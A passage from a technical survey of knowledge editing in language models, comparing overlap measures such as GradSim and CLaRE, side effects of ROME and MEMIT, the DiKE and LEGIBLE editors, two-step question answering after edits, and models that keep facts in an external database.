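Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed measuring the overlap between two facts with GradSim, the cosine of the angle between their gradients. Chang and colleagues used the same measure to compare a fact with its negation. On RippleEdits, edits carried through to entailed facts more often when GradSim was high, with correlations of up to 0.85. But GradSim did not correlate significantly with results for facts that should have stayed the same.

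CLaRE, a measure introduced by Baser and colleagues, is the cosine similarity between a model's internal states for two facts. The states are taken at the last token of each subject's name, in the last layer that seems to store facts. CLaRE is nearly three times as fast as GradSim and needs only a few kilobytes of storage per fact, whereas a gradient is as large as the model itself.

They tested both scores on 1,000 pairs of facts per model, drawn from a collection of 11,427. The table gives the range, across five editors, of each score's rank correlation with the shift in the model's output scores for the unedited fact.

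| Model | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.85 to 0.92 |
| GPT-J | 0.63 to 0.69 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Llama 3 | 0.39 to 0.47 | 0.80 to 0.88 |

A later analysis in the same paper, with the same pairs and editors, gives CLaRE only 0.62 to 0.71 on Llama 3. CLaRE still does better than GradSim, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

Why would gradients predict wanted changes well and disturbances less well? For one weight matrix, the gradient for a fact is gkᵀ, where k is the fact's key and g is the direction in the matrix's output that favours its answer. The cosine between two such gradients is a product:

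cos(g₁k₁ᵀ, g₂k₂ᵀ) = cos(g₁, g₂) × cos(k₁, k₂)

If the keys have a cosine of 0.9 and the output directions have a cosine of 0.1, the product is only 0.09. The edit will reach the second fact almost at full strength because the keys overlap, but it will do little to push the output towards that fact's own answer. GradSim is therefore low for many facts that an edit disturbs. CLaRE compares the internal states from which similar keys arise, rather than the keys.

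CLaRE is therefore good at predicting disturbance but a poor guide to whether the change is wanted, because the test by Baser and colleagues counts any shift in the output, including one that the edit entails. The score may also fail to reflect the relation. A language model processes text from left to right, so its state at the end of an opening "Queen's Park F.C." is the same whether the next words concern the club's sport or its city. CLaRE is then exactly 1 for the two facts.

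Facts about different subjects can also overlap. Baser and colleagues found that disturbances rose sharply once the overlap score passed about 0.7. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen scored above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, about 11 percent of the collection. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88 percent of its close pairs were facts about different subjects.

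Editing one fact in a high-scoring pair doesn't always damage the other. In GPT-2 XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden scored 0.88, but changing Denmark's capital to London changed the log-probability of Stockholm by only 0.07. Baser and colleagues also call some larger changes minimal. For example, changing the language of Germany to English shifted the log-probability of Polish as the language of Poland by 1.43, which is about a fourfold change in probability if these are natural logarithms.

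### Editing one fact about a subject

In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (2025), Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues separated the effect of sharing a subject from that of sharing a relation. They trained networks with the GPT-2 design on artificial facts that linked 200 entities through 50 relations. In one set of facts, every pair of entities was equally likely to be linked. In the other, a few entities had many links and most had few, as in real data. The networks gave the correct answer for about 99 percent of the facts before the researchers used ROME to replace one answer with a new entity.

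| Facts and network | Other facts about the same subject kept | Other facts with the same relation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Even links, 6 layers | 57% | 100% |
| Even links, 12 layers | 40% | 100% |
| Even links, 24 layers | 36% | 99% |
| Uneven links, 6 layers | 48% | 100% |
| Uneven links, 12 layers | 25% | 100% |
| Uneven links, 24 layers | 17% | 100% |

The contrast follows largely from how ROME works. Each artificial sentence puts the subject before the relation, so the network computes the subject's key before it processes the relation. All facts stated with that name as the subject share the key, so editing one changes the vector that later layers use for all of them. Another fact about the subject stays correct only if those layers can still extract its answer from the changed vector.

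Usually they couldn't. The edit scrambled the subject's other attributes rather than simply spreading the new answer to them. In the 12-layer network with uneven links, the old answer to questions about these attributes remained more probable than the inserted entity 82 percent of the time, but it was the network's answer only 25 percent of the time. In at least 57 percent of cases, then, the network's answer was some third entity.

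The edit also pushed the outputs for other subjects, sometimes nearly as hard as those for the edited subject. In the 24-layer network with uneven links, the average push was 5.9 for facts about the same subject and 4.7 for facts with the same relation. About 17 percent of the same-subject facts survived, compared with almost 100 percent of the same-relation facts, so the size of the push can't fully explain the difference.

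An edit was more likely to damage another fact about the same subject if that fact's relation resembled the edited one. Takahashi and colleagues measured this resemblance by comparing the network's vectors for the relations. In the 6-layer network with even links, the average similarity was 0.59 for damaged facts and 0.49 for undamaged ones. Damaged facts had the higher average in all six networks, but the difference was sometimes much smaller.

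They also found that editing a subject with more links lowered overall accuracy more, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.94 in the networks with uneven links. Part of this effect arises because an edit can damage more facts when the subject has 50 than when it has five, so the correlation alone doesn't show that well-connected subjects are more tightly entangled.

### Editing several facts about one subject

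Sometimes several facts about a person or firm change at once. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this case, with an average of 4.9 facts per subject. CounterFact averages 1.1, so it would rarely reveal problems with editing several facts about the same subject.

ROME, MEMIT and PMET did substantially worse when all the edits concerned one subject than when each concerned a different one. Fine-tuning and two other methods were much less sensitive to this, but they were generally less effective at editing. When the last edit in a series had the same subject as the first, it partly undid the first edit, whose score was much lower than when the subjects differed.

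Duan and colleagues trace the problem to the keys, which had a cosine close to 1 for two facts about the same subject. A matrix can return only one output for a given key. Suppose an editor wants the matrix to output (4, 0) to record that a basketball player plays for the Warriors, and (0, 4) to record that he is English. With ROME, the second edit replaces (4, 0) with (0, 4), so the new team is lost unless (0, 4) also encodes it. If MEMIT writes both at once with equal weight, the best compromise is near (2, 2), which may not reliably produce either answer.

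Despite this failure, the model may still be able to hold both changes. Before the edit, one vector already supplied the player's team, nationality and much else. An editing method could search for a single new vector that produces both answers, instead of computing a separate vector for each and trying to store both under the same key.

### DiKE: splitting the subject's representation

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, tried to separate a subject's attributes before changing one of them. Their editor, DiKE, uses a small extra network trained on 4,722 facts about 1,784 subjects. It takes the model's state h for the subject and its state r for the relation, and produces two vectors:

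related part: z₁ = f(W₁h + W₂r)

unrelated part: z₂ = f(W₃h + W₄r)

Here f is a simple nonlinear function. Training pushes the two vectors apart while keeping both similar to h. It also requires the language model to answer correctly for the chosen relation when z₁ replaces h, and for other relations when z₂ replaces h. Finally, it requires a weighted sum of the two vectors to reproduce h.

To change the president of the United States, DiKE searches for an adjustment to z₁ that makes the model name the new president once the two parts are back together. It leaves z₂ alone, since that part should hold facts such as the capital. The recombined state determines the value to write into the weights. If MEMIT would write this value with the change Δ, DiKE writes

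W′ = W + (W₃ᵀW₃ + I)⁻¹Δ

where I is the identity matrix. The extra factor weakens the edit in directions that affect the unrelated part. Along a direction that W₃ stretches by a factor σ, it multiplies the change by 1/(1 + σ²). A direction that W₃ ignores gets the full change, while one with σ = 3 gets a tenth of it.

This filter is less specific than the idea behind it. W₃ is the same for every edit, and the relation enters only through W₄r, which drops out because the derivation ignores f. The filter therefore protects the same directions whether the edit concerns the president or the capital, so it can't protect the capital during one edit and let it change during the next. Only the search for the new value depends on which relation is being edited. The paper's tests partly fit this reading, because searching in the original state instead of the split one caused a substantial drop.

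Zhang and colleagues made 3,085 edits and tested one other fact about each edited subject. The table shows the percentage of these other facts that the model answered correctly.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 65.8 | 87.6 | 80.9 |
| ROME | 49.5 | 50.3 | 53.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.4 | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| MEMIT | 49.6 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
| MEMIT, protecting three other facts about the subject | 49.8 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
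| DiKE | 55.0 | 71.3 | 70.6 |

On Llama 3, MEMIT lost 19 points and DiKE lost 10, a useful improvement, and 99 percent of DiKE's edits succeeded. But on the two larger models, protecting three of the subject's other facts directly, without splitting anything, achieved about half of DiKE's gain over MEMIT. This method requires someone to supply those facts for each edit.

The splitter also worked on subjects and relations absent from its training data. For the closest of these relations, DiKE kept 72.2 percent of the other facts. Zhang and colleagues compare this with 46.0 percent for ROME and 61.5 percent for MEMIT, but the best of the other methods, AlphaEdit, kept 69.3 percent, so DiKE's lead was small. With up to eight simultaneous edits to one subject, DiKE also preserved the subject's other facts better than the other methods.

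### Locality, propagation or both?

These gains are in locality. The only test of propagation uses chain questions from the 3,000-case version of MQuAKE. With Llama 3, DiKE answered 44.4 percent of them correctly, ROME 41.3, AlphaEdit 40.0 and MEMIT 33.9. The unedited model scored 29.6 percent, which is hard to interpret because either the researchers graded it on the old answers or a model can guess many of the invented ones.

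DiKE's three-point lead over ROME may come from better locality. A model needs every fact in a chain to answer a chain question, so if an editor damages fewer facts, the edited model will answer more of these questions even if it is no better at using the edited fact. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lead to splitting the representation, but they did not repeat the chain test with parts of DiKE removed.

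The method might even block some changes that should follow from an edit. Its training treats other facts about the same subject as unrelated whenever the relation and the answer differ. That is often right, but moving the Lyon firm to Osaka should change both its city and its country. A splitter that had learned to put the country in the unrelated part would help preserve "France". The benchmark could then score this failure as a success, because it picks the second fact at random from the subject's other facts. The risk is probably greatest for closely related relations, which the benchmark presents as its hardest test of locality.

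### Separate by degrees

Mehri and Schütze's results suggest that for some relations, a model represents subjects with the same answer similarly, so new learning about a few of them extends to the rest. For other relations, its knowledge behaves more like a flat store of separate facts, at least in their task. Relations lie on a range between these two cases, and recall alone is a poor guide to where a relation falls.

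Even a relation with a clear structure shares the subject's vector with other relations. DiKE's benchmark groups the subject's other facts by how closely their relations resemble the edited one. After ROME edits to Llama 3, accuracy on these facts fell by 24 points for distant relations and 34 for close ones. With AlphaEdit, it fell by 13 points for distant relations, 21 for moderately similar ones and 14 for close ones. So the closest relations are not always the most entangled, and the damage depends on the editing method as well as the model.

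DiKE's results suggest that these attributes are at least partly separable, since a small network can find changes that leave more of them intact. They are less separate than the five processes that Shai and colleagues studied, each of which had its own directions, nearly perpendicular to those of the others. DiKE's remaining damage could come from entanglement in the model or from an imperfect splitter, and we can't tell which from its scores.

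Six of Mehri and Schütze's relations would suit a direct test because they describe the same pool of 300 towns: region, official language, latitude, longitude, elevation and population. Researchers could measure the angle between the directions for each pair of relations, then change one attribute and check the other five. If editing a town's population changed its latitude, that would be damage. But an edit that moves a town in Borneo to an Arctic latitude should also change its region.

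## Two-step questions: writing a fact in the form the model reads

After an edit, a language model can usually state the new fact but often can't use it as a step towards another answer. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found that fine-tuning teaches a model to say the new answer but mostly leaves the old one in the internal state that the next step depends on. Correcting that state more than doubled accuracy on two-step questions. This suggests that different questions share some parts of the model, and that ordinary fine-tuning misses them.

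### One edit and its bridge

Suppose an editor changes a French woman's citizenship to Japanese. The model should now answer "Japan" when asked for her country, and name the emperor of Japan instead of the president of France when asked for her country's head of state. The second question never mentions Japan, the bridge entity, so the model has to get from the woman to Japan and then from Japan to the emperor.

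If the model answers without writing out the steps, it has to do both in one pass through its layers. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that the bridge entity emerges in the early layers and that later layers carry out the second step. If Japan emerges too late, the layers that could have supplied its head of state have already run. Copying an internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one produced the right answer in up to 66 percent of the cases a model had got wrong. This figure is an upper limit because it counts a case as a success if any such copy worked.

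Unedited models often fail at this too. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights recalled almost all the individual facts behind 20 two-step questions but answered only 11 or 12 of the questions correctly in their first wording. They often gave the bridge instead of the answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined MQuAKE questions for which Llama 3 8B recalled every individual fact. The model correctly answered 59 percent of the two-step questions and 41 percent of those with three or four steps.

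Accuracy on two-step questions depends heavily on which fact was edited. If the edit gives Japan a new head of state, the answer is the new name itself, which fine-tuning has just trained the model to produce. If the edit changes the woman's citizenship, the answer is an old fact about Japan. Of the 300 two-step MQuAKE cases that Shi used with one model, 241 ended in the newly written answer. Across three models, ordinary fine-tuning got 81 to 89 percent of questions right when the new fact came last, but only about 30 percent when it came first. A good overall score can therefore hide poor results on questions where the new fact comes first.

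Shi calls the harder kind two-hop-curse questions, a name from Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They fine-tuned four models on made-up facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled both facts, and usually gave the right birthplace for Russ's spouse when they wrote out the steps. Without the steps, they did no better than chance. When only the first fact was made up and the second came from pretraining, Llama 3 answered about 20 percent of the questions correctly, although it could recall about 65 percent of the second facts. This mixed case is closest to an edit, where the new fact usually leads to an entity the model learned about in pretraining.

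### Too late, or in too few layers

If a model takes the two steps in different layers, an edit to a single layer may be in the wrong place. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* tests this by applying ROME to different layers of GPT-J. The table shows percentage accuracy on two-step questions and on neighbouring facts from CounterFact that the edit should not have changed.

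| Layers edited | New fact comes first | New fact comes second | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

Writing a new fact into an early layer works better when a question uses it in the first step, and a late layer works better when the question uses it in the second. Because the same fact can be needed in either step, the paper proposes writing copies of it into several layers. With six copies, average accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1 to 31.6 percent. But all of the gain came from questions that used the new fact in the second step, and the copies corrupted most neighbouring facts.

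The copies also made the model more likely to stop at the bridge. Before any edit, the bridge displaced the right answer in 3 percent of the first-position questions that the model would otherwise have got right. This rose to 30 percent with the edit in layer 5 alone, and to 56 percent with six copies.

Layer order can't be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into the early layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into later ones, the order that two-step reasoning needs, and the model still couldn't combine them. They also note that if facts were stored in layers at random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so a model with no other problem should answer about half of the questions.

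Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, propose that fine-tuning stores new facts in layers that the second step of a question doesn't use. Their six models recalled at least 97 percent of new biomedical and academic facts but answered only 5 to 18 percent of questions that chained two of them. Copying a model's own state for the subject from one layer to another multiplied this accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2. The copy added no information, so the model must already have held what it needed. Dai and colleagues then trained the middle layers to resemble later ones, which nearly doubled one model's accuracy on the chained questions. But in Shi's tests on edits, this training did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the harder questions and destroyed most neighbouring facts.

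### Missing circuits

Two other groups blame missing or outdated circuits, the sets of connections a model uses for a particular task. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) traced the bridge entity through Llama 3. When the model answered a two-step question correctly, they could detect the bridge at the last word of the question 68 percent of the time, first at layer 13 on average. In the questions with the most persistent failures, they could detect it only 18 percent of the time, and not until about layer 21.

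They also replaced the bridge at the last word with another entity. For a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, replacing France with China should change the answer to the renminbi. This worked 85 percent of the time in Llama 3 and 97 percent in Qwen2.5, which is good evidence that these models use the bridge.

Yao and colleagues' editor, CaKE, trains the model on exercises that use the new fact. If the new fact is that a person has become Japanese, in one exercise a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must give the page that mentions the person's country. With this training, Llama 3 correctly answered 57.3 percent of MQuAKE's chained questions, compared with 27.6 percent after fine-tuning on the fact alone and 17.6 percent after editing with ROME.

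But these scores combine both kinds of question. When Shi tested the harder kind separately, CaKE got 27 to 34 percent right in three models, about the same as fine-tuning on the new fact and six paraphrases. The practice seems to help mainly with questions whose answer is the new fact.

In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) look for the circuit and train only the weights inside it. Their method, MCircKE, compares the model's activity on a chained question with its activity on the same question about someone else, such as Lionel Messi instead of the football coach Fernando Santos. It scores each connection by its contribution to the difference in the answers and keeps the few thousand highest-scoring ones. On GPT-2 Large, accuracy on chained questions was 50.4 percent with MCircKE and 35.0 percent with CaKE. On GPT-J, MCircKE led by only three percentage points.

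An ablation suggests that the choice of connections matters. In 1,000 cases, training the circuit scored 67.7 percent, compared with 39.3 percent for training the whole model, 26.0 percent for only the feed-forward layers, and 15.1 percent for random connections. However, MCircKE finds each circuit with a chained question built from the original facts, and the test apparently uses the same chain. Someone correcting a fact would have to know in advance which chains matter. Zhao and colleagues found that circuits for different facts overlapped much more than chance would predict, so they may be reusable.

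### One entity, several representations

The second step might also fail because the model represents Japan differently when it is an answer and when it is the subject of a question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied this in small transformers trained from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts. The two-step questions in the training data used about 95 percent of the facts, and the other 5 percent appeared only as single facts. The transformers could answer new two-step questions if the second fact came from the 95 percent, but not if it came from the 5 percent.

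Zhang and colleagues tested whether the networks represented an entity consistently by replacing the bridge's internal state in one question with the state for the same entity from another fact. This usually made the answer wrong early in training but usually left it correct later, and accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time as this change. So the networks learned to combine facts as they came to use one representation of an entity across contexts, one of the meanings of "compositional" from the first section.

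This consistency wasn't enough for the remaining 5 percent of facts. When a question requires only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers just convert it into output. In a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up a fact about an entity not named in the question, which they had never had to do with those facts. Zhang and colleagues then made the lower and upper halves of the network share the same weights, so that both halves could look up every fact. Accuracy on the two types of question that the networks had failed rose from near chance to 97 and 84 percent.

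*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a related problem in networks trained from scratch, which can learn the two facts through separate features that don't connect. Adding examples that map each bridge entity to itself fixed the problem. Ma and colleagues used a similar method against the reversal curse.

### What the second step finds at the bridge

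Shi's explanation also involves a mismatch between representations, but one that editing causes in pretrained models. The bridge in our example is the phrase "the country of citizenship of" followed by the woman's name. Shi compared the model's state at the end of such a phrase with its state at "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan". Shi calls the second state the model's reading of Japan. Later layers use a state of this kind when a question names Japan, so they should also be able to use a similar state at the end of the bridge.

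To find out which layers use the bridge, Shi first replaced its state in unedited models with the reading of the correct country, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacements in layers 2 to 10 raised accuracy from 6 percent to as much as 20 percent, while replacements in late layers had little effect. Naming the country in the question gave 34 percent accuracy. These figures are low partly because the model didn't always know the second fact.

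A second test blocked later words from using the bridge. The model kept 99 percent of its correct answers when the block began at layer 24 of 28, and 86 percent when it began at layer 22. The second step therefore starts using the bridge in the early to middle layers and continues until about layer 24, a range Shi calls the reading window.

Fine-tuning hardly changed what the window contained. At layer 24, the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23 percent of the questions before the edit and in about 38 percent after fine-tuning or CaKE. For instance, after either method edited the birthplace of gelato to Portugal, the model still answered "Rome" when asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated. In other cases, the model named the bridge instead of continuing to the second fact.

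Shi then put the reading of the new entity into the bridge of the edited models. In Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 21–28 percent, depending on the editor, to 54 or 55 percent. In the other two models it reached 35 to 51 percent. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. This experiment is the best evidence for Shi's explanation, because it changes only the suspected cause. It also counts against the idea that edited models lack the circuit for the second step, since that step often worked once it had the right input. But the same replacement gave 68 percent in the unedited Qwen2.5, so fine-tuning must have done some other damage.

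### Training the bridge to match

LEGIBLE, Shi's editor, adds two terms to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖h_t(d(s)) − e_t(o)‖² / ‖e_t(o)‖²

L_keep = average over s′ of ‖h_t(d(s′)) − h⁰_t(d(s′))‖² / ‖h⁰_t(d(s′))‖²

L_LM trains the model to state the new fact. In L_read, s is the woman, o is Japan, and d(s) is a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" plus her name. The bridge, h_t(d(s)), is the edited model's state in layer t at the end of that phrase, and e_t(o) is the original model's reading of Japan in the same layer. If the reading were (3, 4) and the bridge (0, 4), the squared distance between them would be 9, and dividing by the reading's squared length, 25, would give L_read = 0.36. Training pushes L_read towards zero. L_keep uses the same kind of distance to hold the bridges of three other people s′ where they were in the original model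 h⁰, so that these people keep their own countries.

The layer t is the end of the reading window (layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B), and the weight w is 3. The model itself helps generate the phrases, and the training includes no two-step questions. On the test questions, LEGIBLE reduced the typical value of this distance at layer 24 of Qwen2.5 from 0.70 to 0.16, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.79.

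### How much it helped

The table shows the results in percent. The first three rows cover 213 MQuAKE questions in which the new fact comes first. "Own knowledge" is the unedited model's accuracy on the same chains with their original facts. The last three rows show how many facts the edit preserved, out of those the model had known about other subjects with the same relation.

| Test and model | Own knowledge | Fine-tuning | CaKE | AlphaEdit | LEGIBLE |
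|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE, Qwen2.5-7B | 54 | 30 | 27 | 53 | 71 |
| MQuAKE, Llama 3 8B | 51 | 30 | 34 | 46 | 62 |
| MQuAKE, Qwen3-8B | 52 | 30 | 31 | 48 | 63 |
| RippleEdits, Qwen2.5-7B | – | 30 | 31 | – | 63 |
| RippleEdits, Llama 3 8B | – | 26 | 29 | – | 49 |
| RippleEdits, Qwen3-8B | – | 28 | 29 | – | 56 |
| Neighbouring facts, Qwen2.5-7B | – | 42 | 39 | 98 | 66 |
| Neighbouring facts, Llama 3 8B | – | 26 | 25 | 99 | 46 |
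| Neighbouring facts, Qwen3-8B | – | 33 | 31 | 93 | 62 |

The RippleEdits rows are for compositionality I, which contains only the harder kind of question. On compositionality II, where the answer is the newly written object, LEGIBLE had no consistent advantage over CaKE. It did help on the benchmark of Balesni and colleagues, where Llama 3 got 49 percent right with LEGIBLE, compared with 17 percent after fine-tuning and 67 percent when the question named the bridge.

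The scoring is lenient, because the right answer counts wherever it appears in a short output. Under a stricter score, outputs that mention the bridge or the old answer also count as wrong. On Qwen2.5, this lowers LEGIBLE from 71 to 50 percent, fine-tuning from 30 to 15, and the model's own knowledge from 54 to 35, but the order stays the same.

The edited fact worked better than the one from pretraining, but the comparison isn't quite even. The original chain ends with the president of France and the edited one with the emperor of Japan, who may be easier for the model to recall. In an experiment that avoids this problem, Shi used LEGIBLE to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5 already knew, without changing their content, and then asked two-step questions with second relations that were absent from the training. Accuracy rose from 75 to 89 percent, while fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered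 it to 57 percent. Apparently, pretraining also leaves some facts in a form that the second step can't use well.

The exact training target also matters. When Shi replaced the reading of the new entity with the vector that makes the model output the entity's name, and kept the rest of the method the same, accuracy was only 22 or 23 percent. Using the vector that represents the name at the model's input instead gave 25 to 27 percent.

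For each editor, Shi also measured the share of the reading window where the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one. Across 18 editors and settings on Qwen2.5, this share correlated with accuracy at 0.95. On the other two models, with 14 editors and settings each, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.89. Several of these data points appear to be versions of LEGIBLE with different strengths or targets, which probably raises the correlations. But the pattern also held across questions within a single edited model. Models edited with fine-tuning, CaKE and one other method correctly answered 36 to 45 percent of the questions whose bridge matched the new entity in most of the window, and 14 to 24 percent of the rest.

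### When the question doesn't name the edited subject

When the new fact came first, AlphaEdit did almost as well as the model's own knowledge, even though it never sets a target for the bridge. It writes into early layers at the subject's name, where, according to Shi, the model stores its own facts about that subject. In Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit's bridge was closer to the new entity in 68 percent of the window. A weak version of LEGIBLE reached 67 percent, with nearly the same accuracy.

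AlphaEdit usually failed when the new fact was the second step. Suppose the edit gives Japan a new head of state, and the question is still about the head of state of the woman's country. AlphaEdit got only 6 to 12 percent of such questions right, while LEGIBLE got 73 to 94 percent. AlphaEdit's key depends on the word "Japan", which isn't in the question. By the time the model has computed that the country is Japan, it has already passed the edited layers, and the old head of state is still available in later ones.

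Unlike the factored store from the Lyon example, these models seem to have at least two ways to retrieve Japan's head of state, one starting from the word "Japan" and another from an internal state. AlphaEdit changes only the first.

### A shared representation, reached one fact at a time

Shi's replacements work, which implies that the models have reusable parts. The representation of Japan comes from a sentence unrelated to citizenship or heads of state, yet later layers can use it to find the emperor. If an edit writes to this shared representation, the model completes the second step using knowledge it already has. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards only the correct output word, so its loss doesn't favor changing the shared representation.

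However, each fact needs its own connection to that representation. Shi looked for a single linear map that would turn the bridges in Qwen2.5 into usable readings, but a map fitted on half of a set of authors didn't help with the other half. Rewriting 120 facts with the same relation also barely changed accuracy on the relation's other facts.

Longer chains may work differently. In four-step questions, Liu and colleagues could detect the final answer at the last word of the question by about layer 4 of Llama 3 on average, before they could detect the first bridge at the subject's name. They did not find this order in two-step questions. They suggest that the model partly recalls likely answers from the question's wording, alongside any step-by-step computation. Correcting a bridge might not change an answer recalled this way. In the Lyon example, an employee's local language is four links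 away, so the two-step results may not apply to it.

Locality is still a weakness. LEGIBLE lost about a third of the neighbouring facts in Qwen2.5 and more than half in Llama 3. One likely reason is that everyone's citizenship involves the same phrase, so training it to mean Japan for one person can affect others. In an earlier version without L_keep, Qwen2.5 kept only 32 percent of these facts. In a trial with 100 edits, protecting 30 other subjects instead of three raised the share kept from 64 to 80 percent.

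## Models built in separate parts: fact databases, modular dynamics and editable code

The editing methods described so far work with whatever structure training has produced. Some researchers instead build models in separate parts from the start. They keep a language model's facts in a database, give a network separate modules for different kinds of interaction, or write a world model as program code. These designs can protect unrelated knowledge well, but almost nobody has tested whether an edit also updates the predictions that depend on it. Whoever makes the edit must also still find every part that needs to change.

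### Moving facts out of the weights

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained language models to look up specific facts instead of memorising them. Knowing that people have birth dates helps a model with many sentences, but knowing Napoleon's birth date helps with very few. Their models, now known as limited memory language models (LMLMs), keep specific facts like Napoleon's birth date in a database. Each record has an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15, 1769.

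GPT-4o first marked the facts in a small sample of text. A smaller model learned from the sample and marked up about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which produced 54.6 million records. The smaller model also inserted a database lookup before each fact. For example, a training sentence about Napoleon contains the words "Napoleon was born on", a query for his birth date, the value from the database, and then the date as it appeared in the original sentence.

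Ordinary training penalises a model for every token it predicts badly. Zhao and colleagues left the returned values out of the sum:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), for every token xₜ that is not part of a returned value

The model still has to predict the query, so it learns when to look something up and what to look up. It also has to predict the date when it appears a second time, but it can copy the date from the lookup just before, so training does little to make the model memorise it.

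When the trained model writes a query, a program inserts the value of the most similar record, or "unknown" if no record is similar enough. In biographies written by a model with 382 million weights, the share of claims that a reference source supported rose from 14.0 to 31.9 percent. LLaMA 2, with 7 billion weights, reached 34.0 percent. Scores on general language tests hardly changed. The main drawbacks are having to mark up the whole training text and process extra tokens for every lookup.

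### One edited record

Suppose someone changes the Lyon firm's headquarters to Osaka in such a database. If a user asks where the firm is based, the model looks up the firm's headquarters, gets "Osaka" and repeats it. If the user asks which country the firm is in, the answer depends on what the model looks up.

| What the model does | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Looks up the firm's headquarters, then the country of Osaka | Japan |
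| Looks up the firm's country, which has its own record | France |
| Looks up the firm's country, which has no record | "Unknown", or the value of a similar record |
| Looks up nothing and relies on its weights | France, if the weights still hold the old fact |

An edit propagates reliably only when the model looks up a dependent fact through the edited fact, rather than directly. Sample biographies of the footballer Ko Itakura include both kinds of lookup. One model looked up the youth team that had selected him, then that team's tournament. A smaller model looked up "league participation" under Itakura's name and received the 2022 World Cup directly. If an editor changed only his team, the first kind of lookup could lead to a new tournament, while the second would still return the old one.

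The markup process probably makes direct records common. GPT-4o was instructed to extract every fact, so a sentence that places a firm in "Lyon, France" may well produce one record for the city and another for the country. That recreates the flat store outside the network. The same fact can also appear under several relation names, so an editor who corrects one record could miss another. The database has 8.5 million relation names, about one for every six records, and the two models looked up Itakura's national side as "team" and "current team".

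The model also doesn't always use what a query returns. In one sample, a query for the year Itakura joined a club returned the club's name, but the model still wrote "2013".

Zhao and colleagues suggest that editing a fact would be as simple as updating the database, but they didn't test edits, and they say multi-step reasoning is outside the method's current scope. They did test deletion, by fine-tuning a model on questions about 200 invented authors and then deleting the records for 5 percent of the material. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never seen the deleted facts, and performance on everything else stayed the same. Training the weights to forget the same material reduced general performance somewhat.

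This is good evidence of locality. But deletion is easier than editing, because the model doesn't have to give any new answers. Removing every record about an author also doesn't require knowing which facts depend on which.

### Queries without words

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written query with a vector. When the model is about to state a fact, it produces a special marker, and a program uses the model's internal state at that marker to search the database. The database stores ordinary text instead of triples, so it can hold facts that don't fit the pattern of entity, relation and value.

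To make the search work, training pairs each fact with a question that it answers. If f is the model's state just before the fact and q is its state after the question, the extra loss is

ℓ = −log [exp(f·q/τ) / Σₖ exp(f·qₖ/τ)]

The sum covers all the questions in the training batch, and τ is 0.07. All the vectors have length one, so f·q is a cosine. Suppose f has a cosine of 0.9 with its own question and 0.6 with the only other one. The fraction is then 0.99 and the loss is almost zero. If the second cosine is 0.85, the fraction falls to 0.67. Training therefore works hardest to separate facts whose queries are nearly the same. (The full method adds a matching term that starts from the question.)

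The new version retrieves facts much better. With about 360 million weights, it answered 46.5 percent of questions about obscure entities in the PopQA benchmark, compared with 26.6 percent for a rebuilt version of the older method. Not counting the search itself, forming a query took about 2 milliseconds, compared with 29 milliseconds for a version that wrote its questions out.

It may make editing harder, though, because the database now has an entry for every marked piece of text. Wikipedia alone produced about 240 million entries, compared with 145 million for the rebuilt older method, and adding web pages raised the total to 2.2 billion. If 50 pages mention that the firm is in Lyon, there may be 50 entries to change, each with a slightly different vector. If an editor misses one, a search may still find it for some wordings of the question. Each entry is linked to its source document,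 which should help, but Feldman and colleagues did not measure how many copies of a fact a search would find. Like Zhao and colleagues, they tested only deletion.

### What stays in the weights

Both groups also switched off the database to see how much the models had memorised. The table gives scores in percent.

| Model and test | Ordinary training | Database on | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|
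| LMLM, supported claims in biographies | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| LMLM, completing factual statements | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
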